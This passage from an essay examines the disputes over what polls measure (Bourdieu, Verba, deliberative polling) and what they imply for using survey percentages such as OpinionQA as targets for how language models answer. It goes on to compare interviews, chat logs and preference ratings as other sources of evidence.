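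The choice of questions can change the conclusion. Support for freer relations between husbands and wives, and for a less repressive upbringing, rose with social class, while support for teachers who strike fell. A researcher who asks only about family life will therefore conclude that workers are conservative, and one who asks only about strikes will conclude the opposite.

OpinionQA's overall score has the same weakness, because it is an average over the questions Pew chose to ask. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on one subject and 0.7 on another. If the dataset has 200 questions on the first subject and 20 on the second, the average is 0.88. If the question counts are reversed, it is 0.72. Reporting scores by subject helps, but no average can include subjects that pollsters left out.

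Vyalykh (2021), in *And Yet It Does Exist!*, disputes Bourdieu's charge that polled opinion is tendentious, artificial and politically partisan. Bourdieu's best evidence comes from surveys, which also counts against the title of his lecture. He could not have known that women and workers left certain questions unanswered unless someone had asked everyone the same questions. He also says that polls can be useful to social science with the right precautions, so his argument is better read as an objection to headlines about polls than to polling itself.

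The political scientist Sidney Verba made the democratic case for polls in 1996. Citizens who write to officials, donate money or join campaigns tend to be richer and better educated, so politicians hear most from people who already have advantages. A good survey also includes people who don't do these things, and it counts each person once. Verba valued this equal counting, which Blumer had criticized. Surveys don't fully achieve it, since analysts often drop people who say "don't know", but Blumer's preferred alternative would give even more influence to those who speak up.

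The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone who wants to predict whether a strike law will pass needs to know how organized its opponents are, but finding out whether the law suits most people takes a head count. Anne-Katrin Arnold observes that scholars still disagree about what public opinion is, and that some define it as the sum of individual answers. A developer who trains a model on poll percentages has adopted that definition, even if nobody has argued for it.

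### What people think after discussing it

The political scientist James Fishkin accepts counting individual answers but wants people to think before they give them. In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers a questionnaire, reads briefing materials, discusses them in small moderated groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. The second set of answers is meant to show what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the issues.

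In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered voters to Texas for America in One Room, a long weekend of discussion on five subjects, including immigration and the economy. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at home. Among Republicans who attended, support for reducing the number of refugees fell from 66% to 34%. Among Democrats who attended, support for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 83% to 59%. Opinions in the control group changed much less, so news during those weeks can't explain the shift.

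A model that matched Republicans' initial view of refugees would score 1 against the first questionnaire and 0.68 against the second. Anyone who thinks a model should express people's considered views would have to say that this model fails, despite its perfect score on the first questionnaire.

Critics object that in group discussions, like-minded people can talk one another into more extreme positions and confident speakers can dominate. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues looked for these effects in 21 deliberative polls and reported in 2022 that they were neither regular nor strong. Their data are extensive, though two of them developed deliberative polling together. Members of a group also influence one another, so their answers are not independent. With 13 people to a group and a correlation of 0.05 between members' final answers, the 523 participants would provide about as much information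 as 327 separate interviews.

The briefing materials are harder to defend against Bourdieu's criticism, because someone has to choose the subjects, the proposals and the arguments on each side. Organizers ask advisers with opposing views to check the text, which should remove obvious bias, but the advisers may share assumptions that many citizens don't. Comparison with the control group shows that the weekend as a whole changed people's minds, but not whether the facts, the arguments, the experts or being among strangers did so, or whether other materials would have led people to different views. To find out, organizers would have to give different materials to randomly chosen groups.

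The method is also hard to scale, because a weekend of deliberation covers a few dozen proposals and OpinionQA has 1,498 questions. Considered opinion can therefore serve as a check on a survey target for a few important issues, but can't replace it across a whole dataset. Asking a model to predict what the public would conclude after deliberation doesn't solve this problem, because there would be no human answers to test most of the predictions against.

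### From what people answer to what a model should answer

We can't conclude what a model should say from the fact that 60% of people favour a policy without a premise about what the model is for. Santurkar and colleagues took care not to add such a premise when they called their dataset a probe. Four common purposes each require a different premise, and some are easier to defend than others.

#### Simulating a population

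A simulated survey is meant to produce the answers real people would give, so recorded answers are the right target, including guesses and answers given to show support for a party. Lisa Argyle and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model given suitable descriptions of people could reproduce the patterns of answers in many subgroups, a property they called algorithmic fidelity.

Matching the 60–40 split doesn't show whether the public is firm or wavering, which matters when researchers use the simulation for anything beyond the survey, such as predicting the effect of a campaign. James Bisbee and colleagues found a related problem in 2024, when they had ChatGPT play respondents to an American election survey. The averages were often close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little, the relationships between variables were often wrong, and the same prompt gave different results a few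 months later. That model is long out of date, but the same tests are still the right ones for its successors, along with repeated interviews to see how often the simulated people change their answers.

#### Reporting public opinion

A user who asks what Americans think of a policy wants to know what surveys have found. Verba's argument applies here, since no other source comes as close to counting everyone. Bourdieu's complaint about newspapers also applies, so a chatbot should give the percentages along with the question asked, the date and the share who gave no answer.

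A chatbot can also word the result more carefully than a headline does. Zaller and Feldman suggest reading a 55% approval rating for a president to mean that 55% of people are, on balance, positive about him, not that a majority is firmly behind him. None of this requires the model's own answers to follow the distribution. A chatbot could correctly report a 60–40 split every time and still score only 0.6 on OpinionQA's measure, if it always picked "favour" when given the survey question itself. For this purpose, the reply should state the percentages, and sampling from them would only make it less reliable.

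#### Checking for political slant

An auditor who says that a model leans left needs a reference point, and the public's answers provide one that doesn't depend on the auditor's politics. An audit is informative when it finds that a model's answers on many subjects are consistently closer to those of one party's supporters than to those of the other's, after the auditor has allowed for how evenly each group's answers are spread.

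A model can match public opinion without being neutral. If 80% of people favour a policy, a model that gives each side equal weight scores 0.7 and appears to lean towards the minority. A model that endorses the policy four times out of five gets a perfect score, though few of its users would call it neutral. When the public is wrong about the facts, an accurate answer will also look slanted.

Some audits therefore don't use opinion percentages. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that gives models the same request from opposing political positions, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy, and compares the quality and willingness of the replies. This measures equal treatment, which an opinion survey can't measure, but Anthropic was testing its own models alongside its competitors' and used models as graders. Also in 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had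 more than 10,000 Americans judge replies from 24 models to 30 political questions. The judges tended to see the replies as leaning left. Perceptions of slant depend on the judges' own politics, but the judges are responding to the text that users actually read. Survey percentages are probably most useful in an audit for finding subjects that need this closer inspection.

#### Giving advice

The case for matching the public is weakest when someone asks what they should think or do, though there is an argument for it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set to favour one side. Those people's essays leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the opinions they later gave in a survey. A chatbot with one fixed opinion and hundreds of millions of users could push them all the same way. If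 its answers varied in the same proportions as the public's opinions, it would at least push users in different directions.

Recommendations drawn at random to match survey percentages would also be arbitrary, because two people in identical circumstances could ask whether to support a policy and get opposite answers by chance. The percentages show how many people hold a view but not why, and a person making up their mind needs the reasons. If Zaller and Feldman are right about ambivalence, many users already have reasons on both sides and would gain most from help in sorting them. Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that full political neutrality is impossible for a model but that developers can approximate it, for example by presenting several reasonable views. Presenting several views also avoids pushing everyone in one direction, without choosing answers at random.

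People's opinions about a policy are poor evidence of how they want a chatbot to discuss it. Someone can favour the death penalty and still object to a chatbot that recommends it. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on one another's proposals, and Anthropic trained a model on the rules that won broad support. These answers are better evidence because participants were asked directly how a chatbot should behave. Wording, sampling and guesswork can distort them too, and broad support doesn't make a rule fair to those it affects.

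### Sources other than closed questions

Researchers also use methods other than surveys to learn what people think, or what they want from a model. Each method measures something different, usually in a narrower set of people than a good poll reaches.

| Source | What it records | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Closed survey question | A choice from the pollster's list | Potentially a whole population |
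| Open interview | Reasons, doubts and contradictions | Usually a small group |
| Recorded chats with a model | What users ask for and what the model replies | Users of one product |
| Ratings of model replies | Which reply a person likes better | People recruited to rate |

Open interviews come closest to showing the considerations behind an answer. The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed 28 people about equality for a book published in 1981. They readily answered multiple-choice questions, but when they could talk freely they qualified, contradicted or took back what they had said. One man, whom she calls Vincent Sartori, thought that most of the rich didn't deserve their money and was also angry at people who cheat the welfare system. He couldn't decide whether government should guarantee incomes. A survey would have recorded him as for, against or undecided without recording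 his reasons.

A sample of 28 people is too small to show how common Sartori's dilemma is, and larger studies have to sort what people say into categories. In the 1987 study that Zaller and Feldman used, experienced coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of the cases that two of them coded, and about 10% of remarks were too unclear to assign to a side. Language models now make it much cheaper to conduct and code interviews. But if a model does the coding, the way it interprets remarks affects the data on human opinion that models are supposed to match, so people need to check a sample of its work.

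Recorded chats show the requests that closed questions leave out. *Values in the Wild* (2025) analysed 700,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that a little under half involved subjective matters. Such conversations are the best kind of evidence about how a model expresses values in use, but poor evidence of what users believe, since a student who asks for an essay against immigration may be preparing for a debate. The users also chose the product, so the data leave out people who never use a chatbot.

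Ratings measure people's reactions to a model's replies, and developers already use them in training. In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies. Participants also filled in a survey about themselves, so researchers can see whose preferences a model satisfies. But people can give a reply a high score because it was accurate, well written or flattering, or because it agreed with them. Someone who opposes a policy may prefer a balanced reply to one that agrees with them, and researchers could not learn this from the person's survey answer alone.

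A study could measure both how firm people's opinions are and whether people who favour a policy want a chatbot that favours it too. Developers who train on survey percentages currently have to assume that they do. Researchers would ask a probability sample the closed question, then have each person rate chatbot replies that take a side, set out both sides or report the poll result. They would repeat everything a month later to see how much the answers change.
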